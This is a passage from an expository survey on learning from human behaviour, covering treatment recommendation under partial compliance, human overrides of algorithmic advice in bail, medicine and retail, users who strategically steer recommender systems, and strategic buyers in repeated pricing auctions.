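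If the learner leaves the choice to the clinician, every patient gets the treatment that works, so the recommendation value is 1. A rule that the learner imposes can't distinguish between the patients, so it helps half of them whichever treatment it picks, and its value is 1/2. Real clinicians are less reliable, but if one picks the right treatment with probability p, leaving the choice to her has value p, which is better than imposing a rule whenever p is greater than 1/2.

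The same example defeats the method from the previous section for recovering treatment effects. Under discretion, half the patients get each treatment and all recover. Under the other recommendation, all get treatment 1 and half recover. If m₁ and m₂ are the treatments' success rates, the equations are

1 = 0.5 · m₁ + 0.5 · m₂

0.5 = m₁

and the solution gives treatment 2 a success rate of 150 percent. The method assumes that the difference between treatments doesn't depend on compliance type, whereas this clinician chooses by exactly that difference. An impossible answer at least gives a warning. If the right treatment worked only 60 percent of the time, the estimate for treatment 2 would be a plausible 90 percent, and the truth would be 30.

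### What BRACE does

Della Penna's algorithm from the previous section is called BRACE, for "bandits with recommendations, abstention, and certified effects". Its user first chooses a target: the best recommendation policy, the best treatment rule, or valid intervals for the treatment values. BRACE then issues all recommendations equally often and checks the evidence after 1, 2, 4, 8 people and so on. At each check, it calculates an interval for the value of every policy. For either of the first two targets, it stops exploring when one policy's interval is entirely above all the others. It then uses the winning recommendation policy from then on, or reports the winning treatment rule for use if someone can later impose it. If the user wants only intervals, BRACE keeps exploring and updating them.

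To estimate treatment values, BRACE needs the compliance matrix P, which has a row for each recommendation showing what share of people take each treatment. In the training-course example, the rows are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7). Solving for the treatment values means inverting this matrix, which magnifies errors if the rows are nearly the same. BRACE inverts it only if

‖P⁻¹‖ · a ≤ 1/2

where a is the error it allows for in any row, and ‖P⁻¹‖ is the most by which inversion can magnify errors. In the course example, the magnification is 2.5, so a can be at most 0.2, which takes one or two thousand people at 95 percent confidence. With only 4 percent compliers and the rest split evenly between always-takers and never-takers, the magnification is 25, and BRACE needs more than 100,000 people before it reports anything narrower than the full range. This check uses only take-up, so it guards against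 weak instruments but can't detect the problem in the clinician example.

Della Penna tested BRACE in 2026 in small simulated settings, with ten runs of each. The table shows the best achievable values in four of these settings.

| Simulated setting | Best recommendation policy | Best imposed treatment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone complies | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| The clinician has private information | 1.00 | 0.50 |
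| The instrument is valid, but the two targets differ | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| The current way of giving advice is a bottleneck | 0.69 | 0.90 |

BRACE found the right treatment rule in every run with a strong instrument and in nine of ten runs in the bottleneck setting. When the instrument was weak and the treatments differed only slightly, BRACE made no choice, while other methods chose the wrong treatment in 10 to 70 percent of runs. In another setting with a weak instrument, adding a third recommendation narrowed the interval's width from 1.07 to 0.18. Outcomes lie between 0 and 1, so the wider interval ruled out nothing. With the narrower one, a variant of BRACE could identify the right treatment.

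This caution increases regret when the problem is easy. In one easy setting, BRACE had a regret of 167 while learning which recommendation was best, compared with less than 1 for an algorithm that simply credits each outcome to the treatment taken. When treatment effects varied with compliance type, a learner that aimed for the best recommendation achieved a value of 0.95, while standard instrumental-variable methods picked a treatment rule with a value of 0.45. Della Penna built each setting to isolate one difficulty, so these results illustrate how methods fail but don't show how common each failure is.

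### Advice that is worse when people half follow it

The clinician overrides for a good reason. Other people override out of habit, and when one decision leads to another, this can turn the best plan into harmful advice. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, model a person who follows each recommendation with probability θ, which they call the adherence level, and otherwise does what she has always done:

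policy in effect = θ · recommended policy + (1 − θ) · habit

Suppose a doctor usually prescribes an old drug, which is worth 6 to the patient. A new drug is worth 10 if she raises the dose after a week and 0 if she doesn't, and her habit is to leave doses alone. The best plan is to prescribe the new drug and then raise the dose. If she follows each piece of advice half the time, three things can happen:

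| First decision | Second decision | Probability | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old drug | None | 1/2 | 6 |
| New drug | Raises the dose | 1/4 | 10 |
| New drug | Leaves the dose alone | 1/4 | 0 |

The average is 5.5, which is worse than the 6 she got before any advice. For any θ, the average is 6(1 − θ) + 10θ². This is below 6 whenever she follows some, but less than 60 percent, of the advice. The lowest average is 5.1, when θ is 0.3.

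The principal can find better advice by working backwards. Once a patient is on the new drug, the principal should always recommend the higher dose, which makes the new drug worth 10θ on average. So it should recommend the new drug only if 10θ is more than 6. The same calculation works for longer sequences, and Grand-Clément and Pauphilet show that it is no harder than ordinary planning.

They prove that for any θ strictly between 0 and 1, there are problems in which advice that would be optimal under full compliance does worse than the habit by an arbitrarily large margin. Advice that takes θ into account never does worse than the habit on average, since the principal can always recommend the habit itself. As θ rises, the best advice changes only at certain thresholds, and above the last of them it is the same as the best advice under full compliance. If decisions don't affect one another,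 as with patients who arrive separately and need one decision each, the advice doesn't need to be adjusted for θ.

In Grand-Clément and Pauphilet's 2022 simulation of a machine that wears out, the operator's habit was never to repair it. Ignoring partial compliance made no difference if the compliance rate θ was at least 0.88, but at lower rates it lost up to 13 percent of the achievable return. With a more sensible habit, the loss was at most 4 percent. Some field evidence also suggests that anticipating overrides helps. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study by Sun and colleagues in the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba, where software recommended box sizes and workers often chose larger boxes. Changing the recommendation for orders that workers were likely to override reduced noncompliance by 19 percent and packing time by 4.5 percent.

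An average compliance rate isn't always enough to plan with. If half of all doctors follow every recommendation and the other half follow none, the plan with the new drug is worth 10 to half of the patients and 6 to the rest, for an average of 8. If each doctor instead has a 50% chance of following each recommendation, independently each time, the average is 5.5. To distinguish the two cases, the principal needs a log that links each doctor's first decision to her second.

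### Learning who listens, and when to say nothing

A principal that doesn't know θ can estimate it from how often people follow its recommendations. In *A Q-learning Approach for Adherence-Aware Recommendations*, Faros, Dave and Malikopoulos (2023) update such an estimate while learning which advice works best. They assume that the principal knows the person's habit and that the habit never varies, because otherwise the principal couldn't tell a habitual action from a followed recommendation. Even then, the principal should leave out cases where habit and advice agree. If they agree half the time and θ is 0.5, counting every case would give an estimate of 0.75.

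Assuming a single compliance rate is also a simplification. *Algorithm Aversion: Evidence from Ridesharing Drivers* finds that drivers are less likely to follow an algorithm's suggested locations when the advice conflicts with their own past experience or with what their peers are doing.

*Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) allows the probability of compliance to depend on both the situation and the advice.

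Their first algorithm starts by assuming that people will follow all advice. It plans on that basis and lowers its estimates of compliance as people ignore advice. This works because the best achievable result never falls when compliance rises, so a high estimate of compliance is also a high estimate of what the advice could achieve. The algorithm therefore keeps trying promising advice until the data show that people won't take it. If the principal already knows the environment and the person's habit, the algorithm needs on the order of H²S²A/ε² rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors, where H is the number of steps, S the number of situations, A the number of actions and ε the error. A comparable general-purpose method needs H times as many.

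Chen and colleagues also let the principal stay silent, in which case the person follows her habit. To discourage needless advice, they subtract a penalty β for each recommendation. The principal then gives advice only where advising well from that point on gains at least β over staying silent to the end. If β is hard to choose, a user can instead set a budget, such as three pieces of advice per game. In 2023, they simulated a video game in which a player steers a bird past walls to collect stars. With β at 0.3 stars, the algorithm gave a star-chasing player almost no advice in the stretch with few walls and advised her mainly in the stretches where she tended to crash.

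### How often people override advice, and whether it helps

Overrides can help only if people have information that the algorithm lacks, and use it well. In *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026) tested overrides at a Chinese vending-machine company by randomly assigning 553 workers to one of three restocking rules. Some could not override the algorithm, some could do so freely, and some could reduce its orders for at most two products per machine. Free overrides cut inventory by 1.95 percent but also cut sales by 1.19 percent. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28 percent without hurting sales, because workers made better choices about which products to override.

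Bail judges differ in how well they override an algorithm's recommendations. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang use data from a US city between 2016 and 2020 and find that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, with most of those overrides no better than random. The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. According to a 2024 summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, *Algorithms, Judicial Discretion, and Pretrial Decisions*, judges overrode 12 percent of recommendations to release and 54 percent of recommendations to detain. Pretrial misconduct was 2.4 percentage points higher than it would have been under the algorithm at the same release rate. The better judges paid more attention to relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, such as drug problems. The other judges released fewer people after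 hearing an unrelated case in which a released defendant had been arrested for a violent felony.

*Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied parole cases in Georgia from 2013 to 2015 in which the risk score was near a cutoff between levels of supervision. Parole officers overrode the recommended level in about 26 percent of them. Overrides towards stricter supervision reduced reoffending, and overrides towards lighter supervision had no significant effect. This doesn't show that officers picked the right people, because stricter supervision might reduce reoffending for anyone near the cutoff.

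Explanations may help people choose which advice to reject. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment on lending in which seeing the algorithm's reasons didn't make loan officers disagree much more often, but made their overrides more accurate. Most gains came from a few cases in which the reasons seemed inconsistent, and frequent disagreement made decisions worse.

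Theorists often use clinicians as their example, but there is surprisingly little evidence from medicine about clinicians overriding advice. Of the 50 studies in *Performance of predictive AI-based clinical decision support systems across clinical domains*, only four reported how often clinicians overrode alerts, with rates from 12 to 38 percent. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the software's diagnosis in 21 percent of the cases where it differed from their own. They were right in 32 percent of the cases where they rejected it and 96 percent of the cases where they accepted it. The software had analysed the same images, so the clinicians probably had little private information to add.

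People may also have discretion and barely use it. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) reports a randomized trica in which 50 professional analysts worked with an AI agent. For each of several decisions with two defensible answers, the agent favoured one chosen at random. On the analytical decisions, the analysts chose that answer 86 percent of the time. Because both answers were defensible, this isn't evidence of bad decisions, but the analysts' own judgment had little influence on the results. Their explanations didn't reveal this. Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin found in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?* that 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments when justifying their choices, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

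### Keeping discretion or planning to replace it

One reason to aim at recommendation value is that it measures what will happen to the people now receiving advice. The principal can estimate it by randomizing recommendations, without assuming that treatment effects are the same for every compliance type. It also includes the benefit of people acting on private information, as in the clinician example.

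An estimate of recommendation value is limited to one group of people and one way of advising them. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* compares bail cases with and without an explicit recommendation. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in marginal cases. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that judges' decisions changed even where the algorithm's predictions of risk did not. A hospital that rewords its alerts or hires new doctors may therefore find that its old estimates no longer apply. A treatment rule can remain valid after such changes, and Della Penna adds that patients may prefer one because they can understand and contest it. But estimating a treatment rule requires stronger assumptions, which are least plausible where discretion is most valuable.

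A principal can pursue one target while learning about the other. An extension of BRACE uses the best recommendation policy it has found while estimating treatment values from the same log. The principal can also randomize the right to override, as the vending company did, and directly measure what discretion adds. The vending and bail results suggest that unlimited discretion is a poor default, but that removing all discretion would waste what some people know.

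Where discretion helps, the principal can try to record the information it relies on. If the clinician noted which treatment she expected to work, the learner could add her note to the patient's features, and an imposed rule could also achieve 1. Her note would be reliable only if she had no reason to change it to get the treatment she wanted.

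## Users who act now to shape what they are shown later

A clinician who overrides a recommendation is usually thinking about the current patient, but someone who uses the same music or video service every day also has reason to think about her later recommendations, because what she clicks on today affects what the service shows her tomorrow. She may skip a video she would enjoy, or "like" a song she hates, to get a better feed. Her log then reflects both her tastes and her attempts to steer the platform.

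### Naive and strategic users

Cen and colleagues model a platform that tries to infer a user's type. In each round it recommends an item, the user responds, for example by clicking or not, and the platform updates its beliefs about her type. A fixed algorithm turns those beliefs into the next recommendation. A naive user ignores the platform's learning, so she behaves the same way under every algorithm. A strategic user knows the algorithm and works out what the platform would eventually believe about her under each way of behaving. She then chooses the behaviour that gives her the most long-run value from her feed, minus a penalty for departing from her natural behaviour.

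Suppose a platform sorts users into only three types: people who click only on horror films, people who click only on comedies, and people who click on both. One user likes 80 percent of horror films and 20 percent of comedies. If she clicks on everything she likes, her first click on a comedy rules out the horror-only type, so the platform classifies her as liking both and shows her equal numbers of each. If she skips every comedy, including the ones she would enjoy, the platform classifies her as a horror fan and fills 99 percent of her feed with horror.

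| Per 100 items shown | If she is naive | If she is strategic |
|---|---|---|
| Horror films in the feed | 50 | 99 |
| Clicks on horror films | 40 | 79 |
| Clicks on comedies | 10 | 0 |

Her tastes are the same in both columns, but anyone reading the second log would think she dislikes comedies. The platform gains too, since it gets 79 clicks instead of 50. Cen and colleagues prove that strategic users can help a platform in this way if the two sides' interests are close enough and the algorithm stays the same.

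The platform can make wrong predictions when it uses the log to judge a different algorithm. Suppose it considers showing everyone half horror and half comedy, whatever they click on. From the strategic user's log, it would predict 40 clicks per 100 items, all on horror, while a naive user's log would give the correct prediction of 50. The strategic user would click on more items than her log suggests because she has no reason to skip the comedies she likes once her clicks no longer affect her feed.

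Errors of this kind can reverse a decision. Cen and colleagues construct cases in which a platform predicts from its log that showing less toxic content would lose clicks, when it would actually gain them because the user would respond by presenting herself as a different type. They also prove that, for some users, the prediction can be almost as wrong as possible even if the new algorithm is very close to the old one and the platform can represent nearly any behaviour. With naive users, a platform with detailed enough models can predict the effect of the change to any desired accuracy.

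A more detailed model can give the platform worse results when users are strategic. Suppose the platform adds a fourth type that matches the horror fan's selective clicking more closely, but gives that type a feed she likes less. Skipping comedies no longer gets her what she wants, and her next-best behavior may give the platform fewer clicks. Delaying the use of new data limits what impatient users gain from misleading signals, but it doesn't help in this model because users care only about the long run.

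### A music player with random songs

If people are naive, their response to a song shouldn't depend on what they believe about the algorithm or on whether they expect recommendations later. The same three researchers, together with Jennifer Allen and Hannah Li, tested both predictions in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They ran the experiment online in 2023 with 750 participants, and analysed 657 after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or behaved in extremely unusual ways.

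Each participant used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player drew songs at random from a bank of 196, so participants' actions did not affect which songs came next. The groups differed only in what they were told. At the start, a random half of the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend music to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, the researchers also randomly divided all participants into three groups. They told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to how long they listened to each song, and gave the third no information about how it learned.

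Participants told about likes and dislikes rated an average of 11.7 songs in the second session, compared with 6.4 for those told about listening time. The paper's abstract reports a 1.9-fold difference, but these averages give a ratio of about 1.8. Compared with people who received no information, the first group rated about three more songs and the second about three fewer.

The descriptions had no significant effect on average listening time. But someone who wants to show her tastes through listening time should stay longer on songs she wants more of and cut the others short, which increases the spread of her listening times more than the average. The spread increased among participants told about listening time and shrank among those told about likes, but neither change was statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons.

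Expecting recommendations had a broader effect. Participants who expected them rated 3.6 more songs, skipped 3.0 more songs within the first five seconds, and made 6.9 more clicks on the player's other controls. They also listened to each song for about a fifth less time. They seem to have sacrificed some enjoyment to give the algorithm more feedback. The effect on ratings was larger among people who often used music recommendation services (4.7 extra ratings) than among those who rarely did (1.5), presumably because frequent users have more to gain from good recommendations.

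The researchers argue that a demand effect, in which participants do what they think the experimenters want, can't be the main explanation for the results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, which didn't reveal how the algorithm worked, yet the description affected every kind of behaviour the researchers measured. Participants told about listening time also rated fewer songs, although their instructions didn't mention ratings. Expecting recommendations led participants under 35 to make 5.6 more fast skips, but older participants made only 1.3 more, and there is no obvious reason for a demand effect to depend on age.

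These arguments leave some room for doubt. People who read that an algorithm is trying to learn their tastes may press more buttons just to be helpful. And if participants rated songs to get better recommendations, learning that ratings mattered should have had more effect on those who expected recommendations, but the experiment found no clear sign of this. The researchers allow that steering may have become a habit that people keep up even when they have nothing to gain.

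In a survey afterwards, the researchers asked whether participants ever "talk" to their algorithms or hide things from them on the services they normally use. About 47 percent described clearly strategic behaviour, 28 percent described none, and the other answers were ambiguous. One participant hated a Blink-182 song in the experiment but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others said they browse privately or keep several accounts so that a passing interest won't affect their feeds. The 47 percent figure is rough because the question included examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted some people to agree, and because ChatGPT classified the answers in ten separate sessions with widely varying results.

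An experiment on a laboratory music player can't show how often people act strategically on real services. The participants read what information the algorithm used, whereas users of real platforms have to guess from experience. The experiment measured average effects, so it doesn't show how many participants were strategic, and the songs were random, so it couldn't test whether strategic behaviour would have got them better music. It also doesn't show whether the extra ratings were false. This matters because additional honest ratings make the log more informative, whereas skipping songs one likes makes it misleading. The evidence for misleading behaviour comes almost entirely from the survey.

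### How common steering is

Boutilier and colleagues expect strategic behaviour by users to be "relatively limited", if it exists at all. They think users rarely reason about how the whole system will respond, and that those who do act strategically are often trying to help a favourite artist or creator.

Part of the disagreement is about what to call strategic. Suppose a listener plays a track she doesn't much like so that the service will suggest more songs by the same artist. Cen and colleagues would call this strategic. Boutilier and colleagues would call it planning if she thinks the service is trying to help her or won't change its policy, and strategic if she thinks the service is pushing its own favourites and acts to prevent that. In either case the play overstates how much she likes the track, so the distinction doesn't matter to someone analysing the log.

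A platform could run a field experiment to measure how much users steer their recommendations. It could truthfully tell a random group of users that nothing they do in the next hour will affect their recommendations, and show them the same kinds of items as everyone else. Naive users would behave as usual. If people believed the announcement and clicked on different things, the difference would measure how much of their ordinary behaviour is steering. The platform could also check how well a model trained on one group's clicks predicts the other's. If it predicted them well, Boutilier and colleagues would be right for the purposes of learning, no matter how many users say they strategize.

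*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign to promote a social good. The recommender learned from the behaviour the campaign produced, shifted users' feeds between categories of content, and made the platform more engaging even after the campaign ended. A temporary change in behaviour can therefore have a lasting effect on a real feed, which is what strategic users rely on. But the campaign prompted this change, so the experiment doesn't show how many users would deliberately change their behaviour to shape their feeds.

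Simulated users would be a poor substitute for a field experiment. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave language models people's answers to more than 500 questions and asked them to imitate those people in 19 new studies. The models' answers had an average correlation of only 0.20 with the people's own answers. The models were also too rational, so they would probably exaggerate how much real users plan ahead.

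### Users with unusual tastes

Steering matters most to people whose tastes differ from the majority's. Suppose 10 percent of a music service's users are jazz fans and the rest prefer pop. The service plays each new user one pop hit, then recommends the genre she is more likely to prefer. Pop fans skip the hit 10 percent of the time. Jazz fans, who enjoy some hits too, skip it half the time. Of every 100 new users, 9 pop fans and 5 jazz fans skip. Even someone who skips is probably a pop fan, so the service recommends pop to everyone.

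If jazz fans skip every hit, including those they enjoy, then 10 jazz fans and 9 pop fans skip, and the service recommends jazz to all 19. The jazz fans have to exaggerate their dislike of hits because they are few. If they made up half of the users, skipping only the hits they dislike would be enough to get jazz recommendations.

*Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) analyses a game in which the service commits to a policy and then learns from users' choices during an initial phase. In the model, users exaggerate how much they differ from people with other tastes, and this affects minorities in particular. The paper also reports a large online survey, which found that people choose content to influence later recommendations.

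Minorities can do badly even if nobody exaggerates. *Preference Measurement Error, Concentration in Recommendation Systems, and Persuasion* (Haupt, 2025) studies a service that tries to give everyone what they like but sees only noisy signals of their tastes. If the noise affects both groups symmetrically, minority content's share of recommendations never exceeds the minority's share of the population, and may be zero. With other kinds of noise, it can reach twice the minority's population share. In the example, exaggeration raises the share of users who get jazz from zero to 19 percent, close to this maximum of 20 percent. Nearly half of those users are pop fans who happened to dislike the hit, so exaggeration helps jazz fans partly by harming these pop fans.

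A talk summary from Caltech's Linde Institute lists three remedies from the work with Haupt and Hadfield-Menell. The service can use prior information about preferences. It can tell users that it won't base recommendations on content that everyone likes. Or it can start with items that are personalized enough to be informative but that users will probably enjoy. In the example, if the service ignored hits and learned from less popular tracks, jazz fans could play the hits they like without being mistaken for pop fans.

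### Users who act together

Many recommenders infer a user's tastes partly from the behaviour of similar users, so each user's clicks also affect what other people see. Some users take advantage of this. On TikTok, for example, readers have organized to promote books by marginalized authors whose work they believe the algorithm suppresses. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 people who use recommendation platforms and found that 32 had interacted with or avoided content to influence other people's feeds.

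In one model, the platform has limited capacity to learn and keeps only the strongest patterns in its users' ratings. It measures a pattern's strength by its singular value. If n people each give the same item a rating of 1 and rate nothing else, the strength of that pattern is √n. Suppose 100 people rate only a popular book and nine others rate only a niche book, all with a rating of 1. The patterns then have strengths of 10 and 3. If the platform drops every pattern weaker than 4, it learns nothing about the nine and recommends the popular book to them as well.

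Now suppose 20 of the 100 also rate the niche book 0.8, though they have no interest in it. The strength of the weaker pattern rises to about 4.3, so the platform keeps it and recommends the niche book to the nine people who like it. The 20 still get the popular book because they rate it higher. If they had rated the niche book above 1, the platform would have recommended it to them too.

Fedorova and colleagues give conditions under which such "uprating" improves some people's recommendations and makes nobody's worse. Organizers often mean uprating as a protest, but it benefits a platform that wants more engagement. In the example, total ratings rise from 109 to 125.

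They also used Goodreads data on young-adult books to simulate a campaign. They trained a small language model to recommend books, then retrained it on data in which many readers of popular books had added niche titles and authors to their histories. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, and overall accuracy barely changed. However, the simulated campaign included 80 percent of the readers who mainly liked popular books, far more than most real campaigns could recruit. A successful campaign also inflates the majority's apparent interest in niche books in the logged data. Fake accounts could presumably exploit the same weakness to promote something nobody wants.

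### Content that is hard to resist

The users discussed so far can control the signals they send. This is harder for a user who tends to spend more time on some things than she thinks they deserve. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models a user who decides rationally whether to start watching something but impulsively how long to continue. The platform tries to maximise watching time, so it favours tempting content unless she refuses it often enough.

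Suppose a good documentary is worth 10 to her and a gossip video is worth 8, but she watches gossip for twice as long. If most other users are happy with gossip, the platform will show it to her by default. Refusing a gossip video costs her 8 now, but it reveals her preference, so she gets documentaries from then on and gains 2 each time. She has to look more than four recommendations beyond the present one for this to be worthwhile. In general, she refuses only if the number of recommendations she takes into account, including the present one, is greater than

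r(b) / (r(b) − r(a))

where r(b) is the value of the better content and r(a) the value of the tempting content. Here this number is 10/2 = 5. If gossip were worth 9 to her, it would be 10, so the required foresight grows as the two kinds of content become closer in value. A user who doesn't look that far ahead keeps watching gossip, and the platform has no reason to stop showing it.

A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is a small nuisance that lowers her payoff by, say, 1. She can then reveal her preference while still watching some gossip, but she has to watch it less than half the time, or the platform would earn more from gossip than from documentaries. She gets about 4 from the gossip she watches, minus 1 for the button, so revealing her preference lowers her payoff by 5 instead of 8. The number of recommendations she has to consider falls from 5 to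 3.5.

These results are purely theoretical. They assume that the user knows how much she values each kind of content and that the platform understands how users behave. So a real user might have to press the button many times before it had any effect.

### Telling the platform directly

The horror fan skips comedies she would enjoy because each click both plays a film and affects what the platform shows her next. If she could set her feed to "mostly horror", she could click on the occasional comedy without filling her feed with comedies. Her clicks would then be a better guide to her tastes, though the platform would still learn little about comedies because it would seldom show them.

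Cen and colleagues recommend giving users a choice of algorithms, such as a personalized feed and a chronological one, and a way to give meaningful feedback. The choice of algorithms also suits people whose wishes change with their mood. Both controls reduce what users gain from strategic behaviour, so the platform doesn't need to make such behaviour harder. Cen and colleagues call a platform trustworthy if users gain nothing by being strategic and naive users still do reasonably well. The second condition is necessary because a platform that showed only videos nobody liked would also give users no reason to be strategic.

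A control also has to let people say what they mean. A "like" button is already an explicit control, and participants in the music experiment used it more when they expected recommendations. But the participant who pressed "like" for a Blink-182 song she hated could not ask for similar bands without also praising the song. With separate buttons for "I like this" and "more like this", she would not have needed to give a false rating.

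Boutilier and colleagues favour conversations in which users state and correct their preferences and the platform explains its recommendations. They expect this to increase trust and reduce attempts at manipulation. They also point out that every question takes time and effort to answer, and that users have to believe their answers will improve what they see. A platform could weigh the expected benefit of a question against that time and effort before asking it.

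A platform can look for signals that users don't know about. If it sees people using the like button selectively, it might start tracking how fast they scroll instead. Cen and colleagues warn that users will eventually find out and change how they scroll. Users could also change how they use an explicit control if they found out that the platform used it for something it hadn't mentioned, such as choosing advertisements.

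## Learning from people who may mislead the learner

A horror fan who skips comedies to get a better feed may also benefit the platform. Buyers and sellers have more directly opposed interests, because a lower price helps the buyer at the seller's expense. A buyer who expects to return many times has reason to refuse a fair price today so that the seller learns to charge less.

*Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers* (Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed, 2013) studies this problem in online advertising. Web pages often sell ad space through automated auctions, and some attract only one bidder. The seller's revenue then depends on its minimum price, which it has to learn from the prices the same advertiser accepted before.

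Suppose an advertiser values each ad slot at 0.70, but the seller doesn't know this. The seller tries prices of 0.20, 0.40 and 0.60 for ten slots each, then charges whichever price earned the most for the next 100 slots. If she buys whenever the price is below her value, the seller settles on 0.60. If she refuses 0.40 and 0.60 during the trial, she gives up a surplus of 10 × 0.30 + 10 × 0.10 = 4. But the seller then settles on 0.20, which saves her 0.40 on each of the next 100 slots, or 40 in all.

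A seller that assumes the buyer is myopic will misestimate her demand curve, which is how often she would buy at each price. In the log, she always buys at 0.20 and never at 0.40, even though the item is worth 0.70 to her. Ordinary regret does not reveal this mistake, because 0.20 is the best of the three prices given her logged choices. Amin and colleagues therefore use strategic regret, a version of Stackelberg regret that compares the seller's revenue with what the best fixed price would earn from an honest buyer. They also point out that the faster an ordinary algorithm learns, the sooner a dishonest buyer gets her low price.

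One remedy is a longer trial. With 100 slots at each price instead of ten, refusing would cost the advertiser as much as it saved her. The problem also arises in practice. Amin and colleagues cite a 2007 study by Edelman and Ostrovsky, which found that strategic bidding in search advertising reduced sellers' revenue.

### Waiting before using a response

Advertisers often can't wait long for a better price. An advertisement for a new film loses most of its value within months of the release. Models usually capture this with a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, so that a payoff s rounds from now counts γˢ as much as the same payoff today. A discount factor of 0.9 could also mean that the advertiser has a one in ten chance of leaving after each round.

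*Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents* shows how a principal can take advantage of this impatience. The principal waits D rounds before it uses any response. If an agent misleads it now, its decisions over the next D − 1 rounds stay the same, so she can gain only after that. With payoffs between 0 and 1 per round, the most she can gain is

γᴰ + γᴰ⁺¹ + γᴰ⁺² + … = γᴰ / (1 − γ)

For a discount factor of 0.9 and a delay of 50 rounds, the bound is 0.9⁵⁰ / 0.1, or about 0.05. If the principal used each response in the next round, the bound would be 9. Every 22 extra rounds of delay reduce it about tenfold.

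An agent who can gain at most 0.05 from a lie won't give up more than 0.05 to tell it. If the seller waited 50 slots before using its trial results, the advertiser would buy at 0.40 and 0.60, because refusing would cost her 0.30 or 0.10. She might still refuse a price of 0.66, because that would cost her only 0.04. The seller can therefore treat her as a myopic agent whose responses may be slightly wrong, provided that its learning method tolerates such errors.

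Waiting makes learning slower. The simplest approach is to run D copies of a learning algorithm in rotation, so that each copy's last response is D rounds old when that copy runs again. In the worst case, this multiplies regret by D. The increase is often smaller because each copy runs for only T/D rounds. If regret normally grows like T^(3/4), using 50 copies multiplies it by about 2.7.

The 2022 framework does better in some settings by using the waiting time. The table ignores constants and most logarithmic factors. T_γ is 1/(1 − γ), the number of rounds the agent effectively looks ahead, which is 10 if γ is 0.9 and 100 if γ is 0.99.

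| Setting | Regret with myopic agents | Regret with discounting agents |
|---|---|---|
| Pricing, buyer's value fixed | log T | log T + T_γ |
| Pricing, buyer's value varies | √T | √T + T_γ |
| Security game with n targets | n · log T | n · (log T + T_γ) |
| Strategic classification with d features | √d · T^(3/4) | T_γ^(1/4) · √d · T^(3/4) |

In a security game, the principal divides its guards among several targets and an attacker chooses one. The attacker may choose a less valuable target now to draw guards away from a better one. In the classification setting, the long-lived agent could be a tutoring school that prepares students for the same exam every year. The result also covers a stream of different applicants, as long as each discounts the future.

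These bounds assume that the principal knows γ. If it doesn't, it can run copies of its algorithm with delays of 2, 4, 8 and so on and combine what they learn, though this increases regret in some settings. *Learning to Lead* (Wu, Zhong and Yang, 2025) also uses delays when the discount factor is unknown. In its model, the agent reports a private type, possibly falsely, and then takes an action that the principal can't see. Regret is still of order √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

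### Searching with answers that may be slightly wrong

Against an honest buyer with a fixed value, a seller can halve the range of possible prices with each answer, as the navigation app did to find a driver's threshold, but one small lie can make this search fail. Suppose a buyer's value is 0.52 and she will give up as much as 0.05 to mislead the seller. She refuses the first price of 0.50, which costs her only 0.02, and the seller permanently discards every price above it. By also refusing later prices that are within 0.05 of her value, she can bring the final price down to about 0.47. The seller then loses about 0.05 on every sale, so its regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

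Each time the repaired search cuts the range, it keeps a margin equal to a quarter of the current range. If the buyer refuses 0.50, the seller discards only the prices above 0.75, so the buyer's true value stays in the range. Each test leaves three quarters of the range instead of half, so narrowing it to 0.01 takes about 16 tests instead of seven. The margin shrinks with the range, so later tests need more accurate answers and longer delays. With γ at 0.9, the wait grows from about 37 rounds after the first test to about 83 when the range is 0.01 wide. During each wait, the seller charges a price low enough that the buyer has no reason to refuse.

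When the buyer's value varies, the seller estimates the average revenue from each price and drops a price only when it is clearly worse than another. To allow for deceit, the seller widens the margin of error around each estimate by the most that small lies could have changed it.

The security-game algorithm, Clinch, uses a similar margin. It keeps a lower limit on how much protection each target needs and tests a defence from the middle of the remaining possibilities. If the attacker chooses the airport, the airport needs at least about as much protection as it had in the test, so the algorithm raises the airport's limit to just below that level. The number of tests grows roughly in proportion to the number of targets, n, whereas the best earlier method needed a number proportional to n³, even with honest attackers.

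Another approach is never to lower the price, so that a buyer who refuses an offer can at best keep the price from rising. *On consistency of optimal pricing algorithms in repeated posted-price auctions* (2017) proves that a rule of this kind can keep regret over T rounds on the order of log log T against a buyer with a fixed value who discounts the future enough. In a broad class of pricing rules, two price cuts in a row can make regret grow in proportion to T.

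### Agents who have to guess the principal's strategy

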